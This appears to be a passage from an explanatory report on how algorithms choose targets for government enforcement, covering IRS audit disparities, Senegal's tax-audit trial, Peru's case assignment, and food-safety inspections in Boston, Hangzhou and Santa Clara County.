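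Suppose 12 percent of the population is Black, so the odds that a filer is Black start at 12 to 88. Suppose also that the filer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the filer's neighborhood. The odds rise by a factor of 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, to 288 to 88, which is a probability of about 77 percent. Multiplying the factors assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true, but the researchers got similar results using location alone.

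They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. If b is the probability that a filer is Black, and Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the first estimate is

Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b).

The filer in the example adds 0.77 to the total for Black taxpayers and 0.23 to the total for everyone else. Splitting filers this way mixes the two groups, so the estimate tends to be too small. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against b and takes the difference between the line's values at b = 0 and b = 1. This estimate tends to be too large, because even among people of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits. One likely reason is that they have lower incomes on average.

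The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that one estimate was too low and the other too high, as expected.

The first method gives audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second gives a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. The estimated gaps were similar in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

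Part of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as non-claimants. But the IRS also audits Black claimants much more often than other claimants, at rates of 3.00 percent and 1.04 percent by the first method. This difference among claimants accounts for 70 to 73 percent of the overall gap in the researchers' main breakdown, and for anywhere from 32 to 83 percent in other breakdowns.

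The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax, so larger errors don't explain the gap among claimants. Prejudiced examiners are also an unlikely cause, because software selects most of these returns without using race.

### Changing which errors count

Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people who aren't eligible for refundable credits. Elzayn and colleagues used research audits of EITC claimants to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for all unpaid tax instead. They kept the overall audit rate for claimants at its actual level, 1.45 percent.

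| How the IRS chooses EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax from any error | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true unpaid tax from any error | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting returns by the amount of unpaid tax reverses the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. A credit has a maximum value, so the largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Errors about children are more common among Black claimants. Auditors reject at least one dependent on about 27 percent of their returns, compared with 16 percent for other claimants. The researchers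 suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap in audits depended on whether the ranking counted errors other than overclaimed credits. They found no evidence that the gap resulted from ranking returns by the size of overclaims rather than their probability.

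Audit rates are unequal under both targets, and prediction widens the gap in each case. If the IRS knew every true overclaim, it would audit Black claimants about 1.9 times as often as others, compared with 2.6 times when it relies on predictions. One reason may be that birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father, which can make it harder to tell who may claim the child.

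The evidence that the target caused the real gap is indirect, because the IRS's formulas are confidential. But the explanation is convincing, because the simulated search for credit overclaims used largely the same data as the IRS and produced audit rates very close to the actual ones.

Looking for all unpaid tax would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent, which implies that the average cost of an audit would rise from about $34 to $345. The average error found would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200, so the IRS could fail to collect much of the difference and still cover the extra cost. But these audits need more experienced auditors, so the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

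The IRS commissioner wrote to Senator Ron Wyden about the disparities in September 2023. According to Elzayn and colleagues, the agency said it planned to study whether it could conduct more audits of business income by letter, which would make the new target cheaper to pursue. They also point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors, so the agency could change the target itself.

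### Collecting and measuring unpaid tax with the same audits

The IRS uses operational audits to collect unpaid tax and research audits to measure it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* proposes a method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, for doing both with one set of audits. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find, and the IRS can choose to audit some of the highest-ranked returns without a random draw. It groups the rest by predicted amount and selects returns at random, giving those in groups with higher predictions a higher chance of selection. Analysts know each return's chance of selection, so they can weight the results to represent all taxpayers, as researchers did with Greece's border tests.

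Suppose the IRS can audit 50 of 1,000 returns. The 100 high-risk returns have an average error of $1,000, and the other 900 have an average error of $100, so the total is $190,000. Auditing only high-risk returns would find about $50,000, but the IRS would learn nothing about the other 900. Choosing all 50 at random would find about $9,500. Choosing 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk returns at random would find about $41,000 and also allow an unbiased estimate of the total. That estimate could be far off in any one year because each low-risk audit represents 90 returns, so a single $2,000 error in those 10 audits would add $180,000 to the estimate.

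The researchers tested the method on research audits from 2006 to 2014. It found about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates of unpaid tax varied more. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates. Adding a small number of random audits removed much of that bias, but the remaining bias was not guaranteed to be small. The approaches that found the most money tended to audit more high earners and fewer people with accurate returns.

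The test used audits that examined nearly every line of a return, while ordinary audits usually focus on a few issues. To get data of the same quality from a combined program, the IRS would have to make many of its ordinary audits more thorough. According to the paper, the IRS was using this and related research to improve its selection methods.

### More AI tools and fewer auditors

Sources differ widely on how many AI uses the IRS has. The Treasury's public inventory, released in January 2026, lists 61, up from 49 a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. GAO counted 126 active uses on the agency's internal list in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS could leave 65 of the 126 off the public list because they were sensitive or research projects. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration put the total at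 225 in December 2025.

The rise from 126 to 225 listed AI uses in six months may overstate how much the IRS's use of AI grew. GAO found that the IRS sometimes added tools to its list a year or more after work on them began, and that the rules on what to include had changed. Of the 126 uses, 77 were still in development. GAO also found several AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the list.

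The public list contains little about audits. GAO found 43 tools for tax compliance and fraud on the internal list, 18 of them in operation. On the public list, FedScoop found only two deployed tools related to fraud. One combines the output of several models to flag possible fraud for a person to review, and the other creates artificial data for tests and simulations.

The IRS has lost just over a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue agents, who would act on the flags, according to a July 2025 inspector general's report that Sahadi cites. Accounting Today reports that the unit that stops fraudulent refunds had lost 18 percent of its staff by May 2025, and that the inspector general estimated this could let through nearly $360 million in such refunds in the next filing season.

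The research unit behind much of the IRS's AI work lost 63 people who had worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI lost more than three quarters of its staff. One official told GAO that the IRS might not use a model for ranking returns because the agency might have nobody to conduct the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training models. This would affect DIF less because it is trained on research audits, but the number of those was already falling by 2022.

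Sahadi writes that AI could lead to more audits by letter in particular. Danny Werfel, a former IRS commissioner, told her that the agency would need enough trained staff to answer callers' questions. The shortage of experienced auditors also gives the IRS a stronger reason to choose cheap audits. In Black and colleagues' simulation, those audits fell almost entirely on lower-income taxpayers.

In September 2026 the inspector general published a review of five AI tools that help the IRS choose its cases. The IRS was already using all five and classed them as high-impact. Two had no written impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that four of the five had no documents on data testing. Staff said they had checked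 the data and found it suitable. All five tools took data from a warehouse whose internal web page advised users not to rely on the warehouse in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

An impact assessment has to state what a tool is for and how it could affect people. Simulations by Elzayn and colleagues suggest that changing a tool's purpose can reverse which group faces more audits, so the missing documents matter even though they don't prove that the tools select the wrong people. Federal rules gave agencies until April 2026 to complete these assessments and required them to stop using tools that didn't meet the requirements. IRS managers said that as of July the Treasury had given them no guidance on applying the rules. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026 and said it had introduced standard data checks on July 13.

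## Tax inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

In 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every audit themselves, without scores like those the IRS used. From 2018, four economists working with the tax authority tested a scoring algorithm. Inspectors chose about half of the firms to audit, and the algorithm chose most of the others. The inspectors chose better. In the latest version of the study, the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and found 47 percent less evasion.

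The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had long recommended risk scores for tax audits, though the researchers knew of no study that had measured their effect. Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, wrote that discretion lets inspectors use what they know about a firm but also leaves room for misjudgment, bias and corruption.

### How the score worked

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues give the fullest account of the score in *How to target enforcement at scale?* (2022). They combined firms' tax declarations with third-party data on the same firms: customs records of imports and exports, government bodies' records of payments to suppliers, and, in later years, the transactions with each other that firms listed for value-added tax.

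The score counted discrepancies and anomalies. A discrepancy is a mismatch between sources, such as a firm declaring lower sales than its customers report. An anomaly is an unusual figure for a firm of that size and sector, such as a very low profit margin. The last version used four discrepancies and six anomalies. Discrepancies got more weight because a low profit margin may only mean a bad year or a bad manager.

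Suppose a builder declares sales of 100 million CFA francs in a year when government bodies alone paid it 150 million. The rule rates discrepancies from 1 to 10 by size, and this one gets an 8. With a made-up weight of 2, it adds 16 points. The builder's profit margin is also in the most extreme tenth for similar firms, which adds 1 point at a weight of 1, so the score for the year is 17. The rule then adds up the scores for four years, counting recent years slightly more.

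The researchers set the weights by judgment because Senegal had few digitized audit results to learn from and because they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand. The IRS, by contrast, can learn its weights from random audits. Early on, the researchers tried a random forest, which predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators.

The bigger limitation was that only about 28 percent of taxpayers appeared in the third-party records, and large firms appeared more often than small ones. A firm that sells to households for cash may evade a lot of tax without creating any discrepancy that the rule could detect.

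### Who chose which firms

The experiment covered full audits and desk audits. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and can request information for up to 12 months, or four months at smaller firms. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office, and the firm may never know it was audited.

Inspectors first proposed firms to audit, without seeing the algorithm's choices. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and took about as many from the top as the inspectors had proposed. For desk audits, they also chose some firms at random. A committee removed some firms, such as those audited recently. The trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), gives the numbers.

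| Who selected the firm | Full audits | Desk audits |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority only | 150 | 278 |
| Algorithm only | 151 | 285 |
| Both | 16 | 33 |
| Lottery | 0 | 202 |
| Total | 317 | 798 |

The algorithm selected only about one in ten of the firms that the tax authority wanted to audit. One reason is that the authority chose larger firms. In the 2022 draft, its picks declared 53 percent more turnover on average than the algorithm's, partly because the algorithm's rule treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk. Even if both groups hide the same share of their sales, audits of the larger firms bring in more money.

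### Which results are the latest

The reported results have changed a good deal. In a September 2021 draft, also called *How to target enforcement at scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021) found that both methods uncovered equivalent evasion rates. The finding was the same in the January 2022 draft, and Brockmeyer (2024) still reported similar amounts of evasion in a seminar abstract.

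The World Bank published the full paper, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. Its original abstract reported a much worse result for the algorithm than the revised abstract, which Bachas and colleagues later issued under the same paper number. The version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research has the original figures. The revised figures also appear in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), so they are the ones to use.

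| Version | Algorithm's audits, compared with inspectors' | Evasion found by the algorithm's audits |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 draft | 4 points less likely to start | Statistically the same |
| 2024 seminar abstract | Less likely to take place | Similar |
| 2025 paper, original abstract | 18 points less likely to take place | 89% less |
| 2025 paper, revised abstract | 17 points less likely to take place | 47% less |

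The published records don't explain the last revision, but the researchers may have estimated much the same gap both times and first expressed it as a percentage of the wrong total. If the algorithm's audits find 100 francs and the inspectors' find 189, the inspectors have found 89 percent more than the algorithm, which is the same gap as the algorithm finding 47 percent less than the inspectors. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why 18 points became 17.

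The earlier change, from finding similar evasion to finding much less, probably has more to do with data. The 2022 draft used partial audit results, which the researchers planned to replace with better records they were digitizing by hand. The 2025 paper used newly digitized data. The method may have changed too. In 2024 Brockmeyer reported that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower, which would make them better value if they found similar evasion, but the 2025 paper found them less cost-effective.

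World Bank reviewers have since rerun the code on the confidential data. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every table and figure in the main paper and a random sample of those in the appendix. This is good evidence that the results follow from the data and code, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm did worse.

### Knowledge or effort

Inspectors usually know something about the firms they propose and want to audit them, but the algorithm's cases lacked both advantages. Inspectors may have known things that weren't in the data, such as that a restaurant with tiny declared sales is full every night. Or they may have put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen.

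Inspectors could easily do so. Their spreadsheets marked the cases from the algorithm or the lottery as "New methods". The researchers suggested an order that mixed these with the inspectors' own cases, and the head of the tax authority told staff to follow it, but nobody could enforce this. The law also prevented the researchers from changing inspectors' pay to reward work on the new cases.

Skipped audits alone could produce a large gap. Suppose each list has 100 firms, and inspectors audit 60 from their own list and 43 from the algorithm's. If every audit yields 10 million francs, the inspectors' list brings in 600 million and the algorithm's 430 million, or 28 percent less, even though its firms were equally good targets. For the gap to reach 47 percent, audits from the algorithm's list would have to yield about 7.4 million on average. But if the study's 47 percent covers only the audits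 that took place, skipped audits can't directly explain any of it.

The best evidence for reluctance is that inspectors started fewer of the algorithm's audits at almost every firm size. Brockmeyer also found that the firms' observable traits could not explain the lower rate. The IGC, a research center that works on economic growth in developing countries, calls implementation the main bottleneck and attributes the original 18-point gap to full audits. These take a team weeks or months, so an inspector who doubts a case has more reason to avoid it. But those doubts may be well founded. An inspector might skip a firm because of private knowledge that it has gone bankrupt, and the records would look the same if the inspector simply didn't want to do the work.

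The results by type of firm suggest that the explanation is more likely knowledge than neglect. In the 2022 draft, the algorithm's audits were more likely than the inspectors' to find evasion at firms with third-party data, and less likely at firms without it. If inspectors had simply neglected the algorithm's cases, its audits should have done worse at both types of firm. The algorithm's audits also found significantly more evasion relative to turnover in the tax office that handles lawyers, notaries and doctors.

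One objection is that third-party data also makes an audit easier, so even a reluctant inspector might find something. In another part of the experiment, the researchers randomly chose desk audits, regardless of who had selected the firm, and gave inspectors the firm's three main warning signs, sometimes with its tax data in a spreadsheet. Inspectors became more likely to start those audits but did not find significantly more evasion. Saving them work therefore seems to have affected whether they started an audit more than what they found.

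All of this detail comes from the incomplete data, so it is suggestive at best and does not justify putting a number on either explanation.

The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving inspectors an unlabeled mixture of their colleagues' proposals and the algorithm's, so that nobody audited a case they had chosen themselves. The lottery cases come closest to this, because inspectors couldn't tell them from the algorithm's cases and so probably put similar effort into both. Comparing those two groups can show whether the algorithm picks better cases than a lottery, but not whether it picks better cases than inspectors do.

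In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found that an algorithm did better than officials at valuing property for tax in Senegal. They attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. A plausible reason this result differs from the one for tax inspections is that much of a building's value depends on things anyone can record, such as its size and location, while a firm that evades tax tries to keep its income out of the records.

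### Why corruption did not fall

The researchers also surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of which had recently been audited. They planned to measure outcomes including reports of bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. The 2025 paper concludes that selection by algorithm did not reduce corruption.

This is not very surprising. The algorithm chose the firm, but an inspector still did the audit and could still offer to overlook something for a bribe. Firms may also hesitate to admit to bribery in a survey. And a survey made up mostly of audited firms would largely miss bribes paid to stay off the audit list. An algorithm seems more likely to prevent those bribes, since firms can't bribe it.

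### Would a better model have won?

Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have only moderately increased the evasion found. The model was a random forest, according to the replication guide, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues' *README* (2025). The result suggests that the data contained too little information about who was evading tax, and that the simple formula was not the main problem. But the estimate is retrospective, and nobody sent inspectors to audit the firms the random forest would have picked.

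In a retrospective estimate for Italy, Battaglini and co-authors calculated what the tax authority could gain by replacing its least promising audits with ones chosen by a model. This is a less drastic change than the one in Senegal, because the auditors keep their most promising cases.

Any estimate of this kind has to deal with selective labels, usually by filling in missing audit results with those of similar taxpayers. Suppose an authority drops ten audits that found 1,000 euros each, and a model picks ten other taxpayers instead. Audits of people with similar returns found 5,000 euros on average, so the estimated gain is 40,000 euros. But auditors may have passed over those ten for a reason that isn't in the data, such as knowing that a business had closed. If auditing them would have yielded 2,000 euros each, the gain is only 10,000 euros.

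A retrospective estimate also has to assume that staff would carry out the audits a model selects just as well as those they select themselves. The Senegal trial tested this assumption, and inspectors carried out fewer of the model's audits than of their own. The IGC describes a related problem in India, where a model could accurately identify ghost firms but inspections based on it did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned from proxies that did not always correspond to violations officials could act on.

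### Assigning cases in Peru

Ferreira, one of the Senegal researchers, later helped test an algorithm that decided who would handle each case. For *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (2026), Ferreira and Cermeño León worked with OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its legal analysts determine whether firms have broken environmental rules and propose fines. They generally have nine months from the formal charge, which can be extended once by up to three months, before the agency has to drop the case.

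In 2023 OEFA had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. Managers normally assigned cases to analysts. The algorithm instead assigned cases by complexity, deadline and the number of days each stage was likely to take. OEFA generated many possible allocations and kept the one with the highest projected output.

The algorithm first made lists for everyone. OEFA then erased the lists for a randomly chosen control group, and managers reassigned those cases among its analysts, so managers and the algorithm worked with similar cases. The final sample had 39 analysts with 572 cases in the control group, and 56 analysts with 833 cases in the algorithm group.

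Analysts in the control group finished 40.4 percent of their cases by the end of 2023. The algorithm lowered that share by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 42 cases out of 833. The evidence for this is fairly weak, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Without adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, the estimated drop was 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. Reshuffling the groups 1,000 times gave a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Fines and appeals did not differ detectably, so there is no sign that the control group finished more cases by doing worse work.

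Ferreira and Cermeño León's explanation is that managers matched complex cases with experienced analysts, and the algorithm disrupted this matching. This explanation also relies on private knowledge, but about the staff instead of the firms. Effort is a less likely explanation here than in Senegal, because neither group of analysts chose its own cases.

The algorithm was also at a disadvantage. When OEFA ran it in June, 34 of the 104 analysts had not yet been hired, so it assigned cases to them without any information about who they would be. Managers had fewer analysts to consider than usual because the algorithm handled the rest. The researchers acknowledge that this may have improved the managers' choices and exaggerated their advantage over the algorithm.

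OEFA also tried a milder use of the software, adding a suggested completion date to the analyst's spreadsheet for some randomly chosen cases. This raised the share finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. That estimate is about as uncertain as the main one, but a suggested date is easy to add, and managers still decide who gets which case.

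## Restaurant inspections in Boston

Boston's health inspectors have to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but in the mid-2010s they did so for only about 40 percent. Each inspector decided where to go first. In 2016 the city tested whether algorithms could choose better than the inspectors. They could, unlike the one in Senegal, but inspectors mostly kept going to the restaurants they had picked themselves.

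### The prediction contest

The test grew out of a public contest, which Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) describe in *Crowdsourcing City Government*. They ran it with the city, the review site Yelp and DrivenData, a platform for data science competitions. For twelve weeks, entrants could use the results of 34,879 inspections and Yelp's reviews, ratings and business details for Boston restaurants. They had to predict how many violations inspectors would find at each restaurant, with a minor violation, such as standing water, counting as 1 point, a major one as 2 and a severe one, such as poor refrigeration, as 5.

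More than 700 people registered for the contest, and 23 submitted final algorithms. The researchers tested these on 364 inspections from the six weeks after the deadline, so nobody could have fitted an algorithm to their results. The winner, a data scientist in Britain, averaged the predictions of a random forest and a gradient-boosted model.

The scoring rule compared the logarithms of predicted and actual points (after adding 1 to each), so it penalized errors of the same proportion equally. A prediction of 2 points for a restaurant with 5 received the same penalty as a prediction of 20 for a restaurant with 41. A city looking for its dirtiest kitchens would care much more about the second error.

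The researchers therefore also estimated how many points inspectors would have found by using the algorithms. Inspectors found 3,604 points in the 364 real inspections. If they had visited the 364 restaurants that the winning algorithm ranked highest, they would have found an estimated 5,406, or 50 percent more. With the runner-up's algorithm, they would have found 32 percent more. The city could have matched the real total with 219 visits chosen by the winning algorithm.

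Like the retrospective estimates for tax audits, these figures rely on guesses about places nobody inspected, and they assume that inspectors would go where the algorithm sent them.

### Three rankings shuffled into one list

The city tested that assumption from February 1 to March 25, 2016. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. A 2022 draft with the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives more detail but omits Boston's name, which appears in an earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019).

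Before each of four two-week periods, inspectors ranked restaurants in their own ward, usually 15 to 21 of them, in the order they planned to visit them. The city's data staff then added about as many restaurants from each of two other rankings. One used the average number of violations at a restaurant's past inspections. The other came from the contest runner-up's algorithm, a random forest that used past inspections and Yelp data. The city found this algorithm easier to run than the winner's.

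The data staff removed duplicates and shuffled the restaurants into a single list. The city asked inspectors to work down the list in order. The city told them that the extra restaurants came from data on likely violations, but did not mention algorithms.

The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, far too many for the inspectors, who visited 361. Because the order was random, an inspector who followed it would still have visited about the same share of the restaurants from each ranking. The table shows what happened to restaurants that appeared in the top 20 of at least one ranking.

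| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Average of past violations only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest with Yelp data only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one of these | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had picked as one that only an algorithm had picked. Yet they found about 5 more violation points at the restaurants the algorithms had picked, equal to one additional severe violation. The 2019 draft used a slightly different sample and found a smaller advantage for the algorithms, of roughly 50 percent.

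Inspectors skipped most of the algorithms' picks, so the comparison suffers from selective labels. If they visited only the picks they knew to be dirty, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not favored restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings, though they could still have chosen by something else they knew about the restaurants. But the algorithms' advantage would disappear only if their skipped picks averaged less than 4.9 points, under half the average at the ones inspectors visited. That calculation assumes that the inspectors' own skipped picks were as dirty as the ones they visited.

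### What the overrides cost

Inspectors visited 280 restaurants from the top 20s, and 202 of them were in the inspectors' own top 20, including some that an algorithm had also picked. The figures in the 2022 draft imply that those 202 averaged 7.9 points, while the 78 that only algorithms had picked averaged 12.6. The average for all 280 was 9.2. By this rough count, inspectors found about 16 percent more points per visit than they would have by visiting only restaurants like their own picks. If they had visited the same share of every ranking, as the city asked, the average would have been about 10.3.

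Kim and colleagues write in the published abstract that the algorithms' gains "did not result in improved decisions", which seems too strong. They also write that the gains did not fully translate into better decisions, which fits the numbers better. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the pilot had no comparison group of inspectors working without the mixed list.

The city's design also limited the gains because it put all the inspectors' choices on the list. Even if inspectors had followed the list perfectly, more than 40 percent of their visits would have gone to restaurants that only inspectors had picked.

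### A simple average against a random forest

The random forest's picks had only 0.15 more points than the picks based on average past violations. But the two groups had only 29 and 28 restaurants, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 4.1 points better. The pilot shows that a simple average can beat inspectors' choices, but it was too small to rule out that the random forest was better than the average.

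The two rankings also shared many restaurants, which isn't surprising because both used past violations. For a city with few analysts, the average still has a clear advantage because anyone can calculate it in a spreadsheet and an inspector can see why a restaurant is on the list.

Both methods have a weakness because past violations depend partly on who did the inspecting. Chicago's model for ranking food inspections is an extreme case. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that the model's most influential inputs were groups of inspectors, sorted by how often they had found problems. Moving a restaurant from the group that found problems least often to the group that found them most often multiplied its predicted odds of a problem by about 17. Some groups may have been stricter or worked in areas with dirtier restaurants.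 The problem was probably smaller in Boston, because the city ranked restaurants within each ward, where the same few inspectors would have visited most of them.

### Travel, overdue visits and rules of thumb

Inspectors may have had good reasons to ignore the algorithms, which considered only violations. When city staff asked afterward, inspectors most often said the list did not account for distance.

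Glaeser and colleagues compared how far inspectors traveled to their next restaurant with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant that an algorithm had picked. The algorithm's pick was often closer, which makes travel a poor general explanation for the overrides. The comparison isn't conclusive, because inspectors may plan a route for the whole day, and the nearest restaurant can be far from their other stops.

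Overdue visits don't explain much either. The restaurants inspectors picked had gone 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for those picked by the simple average and 153 for those picked by the random forest. These differences could easily be due to chance. If the city had wanted to put overdue restaurants first, it could have sorted them by date without relying on inspectors' judgment.

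Inspectors did not focus on the worst hazards. Restaurants that only the inspectors picked averaged 1.1 severe violations, compared with about 1.5 for the algorithms' picks, though the evidence for this difference is weak. The inspectors' picks also weren't clearly more popular, judging by the number of Yelp reviews.

A more likely explanation is that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb for finding violations. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors were wary of chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The restaurants that only inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple average's picks and 1.7 for the random forest's. The differences for chains and seafood were small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

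Distrust of algorithms seems a less likely explanation, since the city didn't tell inspectors that algorithms were involved, and they reportedly liked the idea of using data. Inspectors also changed wards every two years, which left them little time to become friendly with owners.

The researchers could not measure every goal a city might have. According to the 2019 draft, the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and some departments are sensitive to that. A city could reasonably accept finding fewer violations in order to spread inspections more fairly. But it would be better to build fairness into the ranking than to hope that each inspector corrects the ranking.

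The published article is slightly more favorable to the inspectors than the 2022 draft was. In it, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other goals, but did not substantially improve on them overall.

### Discretion in other departments

Kim and colleagues also contacted inspection departments in the 100 largest US cities and interviewed 55 of them. All 55 gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit.

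The 2022 draft covers only 29 departments but has more detail. More than 70 percent rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 76 percent were behind on their inspections. Seven used data to guide visits. Those that had tried sophisticated models had all gone back to simpler ones. Most of the departments that used no data thought they had too little, but all of them had records of past inspections, which were enough for the simple ranking in Boston.

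Managers mostly defended discretion by saying that inspectors know things that aren't in the model. One mentioned restaurants near a baseball stadium, which may need more inspections as the season approaches. That is sensible, though a city could also add the baseball schedule to its model. Two departments said discretion also helped prevent burnout, which is a reason to keep it even if it doesn't improve the choice of restaurants to inspect.

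Inspectors who have discretion may ignore the recommendations. In one department, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors never used them, and only 17 percent of the others used them weekly. Boston kept experimenting for a few years after its pilot, then returned to its old system, which set priorities only by the required number of inspections and by complaints.

Bail judges don't seem to be much better at overriding algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

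Nearly all the Boston inspectors favored their own picks. A few may have had good reasons, but the pilot was too small to show whether they did, with only about 20 visits per inspector. A city that banned overrides would lose the benefit of its best inspectors' knowledge. To identify those inspectors, a city would have to record each override and inspect a random sample of the skipped restaurants.

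### Food samples in Hangzhou

*Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2024 trial of a model that advised food safety officials in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. The officials first planned where to take 100 batches of food samples using only their own judgment. They then planned another 100 after seeing the model's risk score for each type of location. The same team collected the samples for both plans.

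| Type of location | Batches without scores (failed) | Batches with scores (failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 37 (7) | 15 (3) |
| Fresh food stores | 23 (0) | 0 |
| Restaurants | 20 (2) | 41 (4) |
| Wholesale markets | 14 (0) | 14 (0) |
| Small grocery stores | 4 (0) | 15 (1) |
| Other | 2 (0) | 15 (3) |
| Total | 100 (9) | 100 (11) |

A difference of two failed batches is weak evidence for the improvement in detection that Wang and colleagues report. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size. If the true failure rates were 9 and 11 percent, each plan would need about 3,500 batches for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial also covered only one city in one month.

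Officials took no samples from location types with very low scores and spread the batches almost evenly over the others, with 13 to 15 for each. The table combines three sizes of restaurant. Farmers' markets had the highest score, yet officials sampled them less than half as often as they had planned without the model. About one batch in five from these markets failed under either plan.

If officials had kept their original plan and only moved the 23 batches from fresh food stores to farmers' markets, they could have expected about 13 failures. The model helped them see where not to look, but they then ignored most of what it implied about the remaining places. The paper's text and table give different scores for several location types, though farmers' markets come first in both.

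The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. The researchers developed it with more than 11 million inspection records, and it predicted high-risk cities better than several other machine-learning models on data from 2022. But in the field trial, the researchers did not compare it with a simple ranking by past failure rates, which might have produced much the same advice for officials.

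### Closures that past inspections did not predict

The risk score in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* missed all eight vermin closures in Santa Clara County because a restaurant can pass an inspection and get rats a month later. The risk score starts as the number of points a restaurant lost at its last inspection and shrinks by about 1 percent a day. A restaurant that got 91 out of 100 starts with a risk score of 9, which falls to 3.3 after 100 days. Six of the eight restaurants had got 82 or more at their last inspection, so their risk scores started low and fell every day until they closed.

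The paper claims that no score based only on past inspections could have flagged these restaurants, but it tested only a few simple versions. Chicago's model gives a restaurant a higher risk score the longer it has gone without an inspection. A score like that might have flagged some of the eight, though probably along with many clean restaurants.

The score's 69-day advantage over inspecting in date order also came from an unequal comparison. The researchers allowed enough capacity to inspect only 30 percent of restaurants when using the score, but all of them when going in date order. Inspections guided by the score found only 49 percent of the major violations, compared with 90 percent for those in date order. Adding each restaurant's historical rate of major violations didn't improve the score, so here too the simpler method did just as well.

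Adding new information helped more. The researchers had a language model look for safety hazards in reviews posted since a restaurant's last inspection. It flagged seven of the eight closures, on average 117 days ahead. In four cases, the flag came on the day a review appeared.

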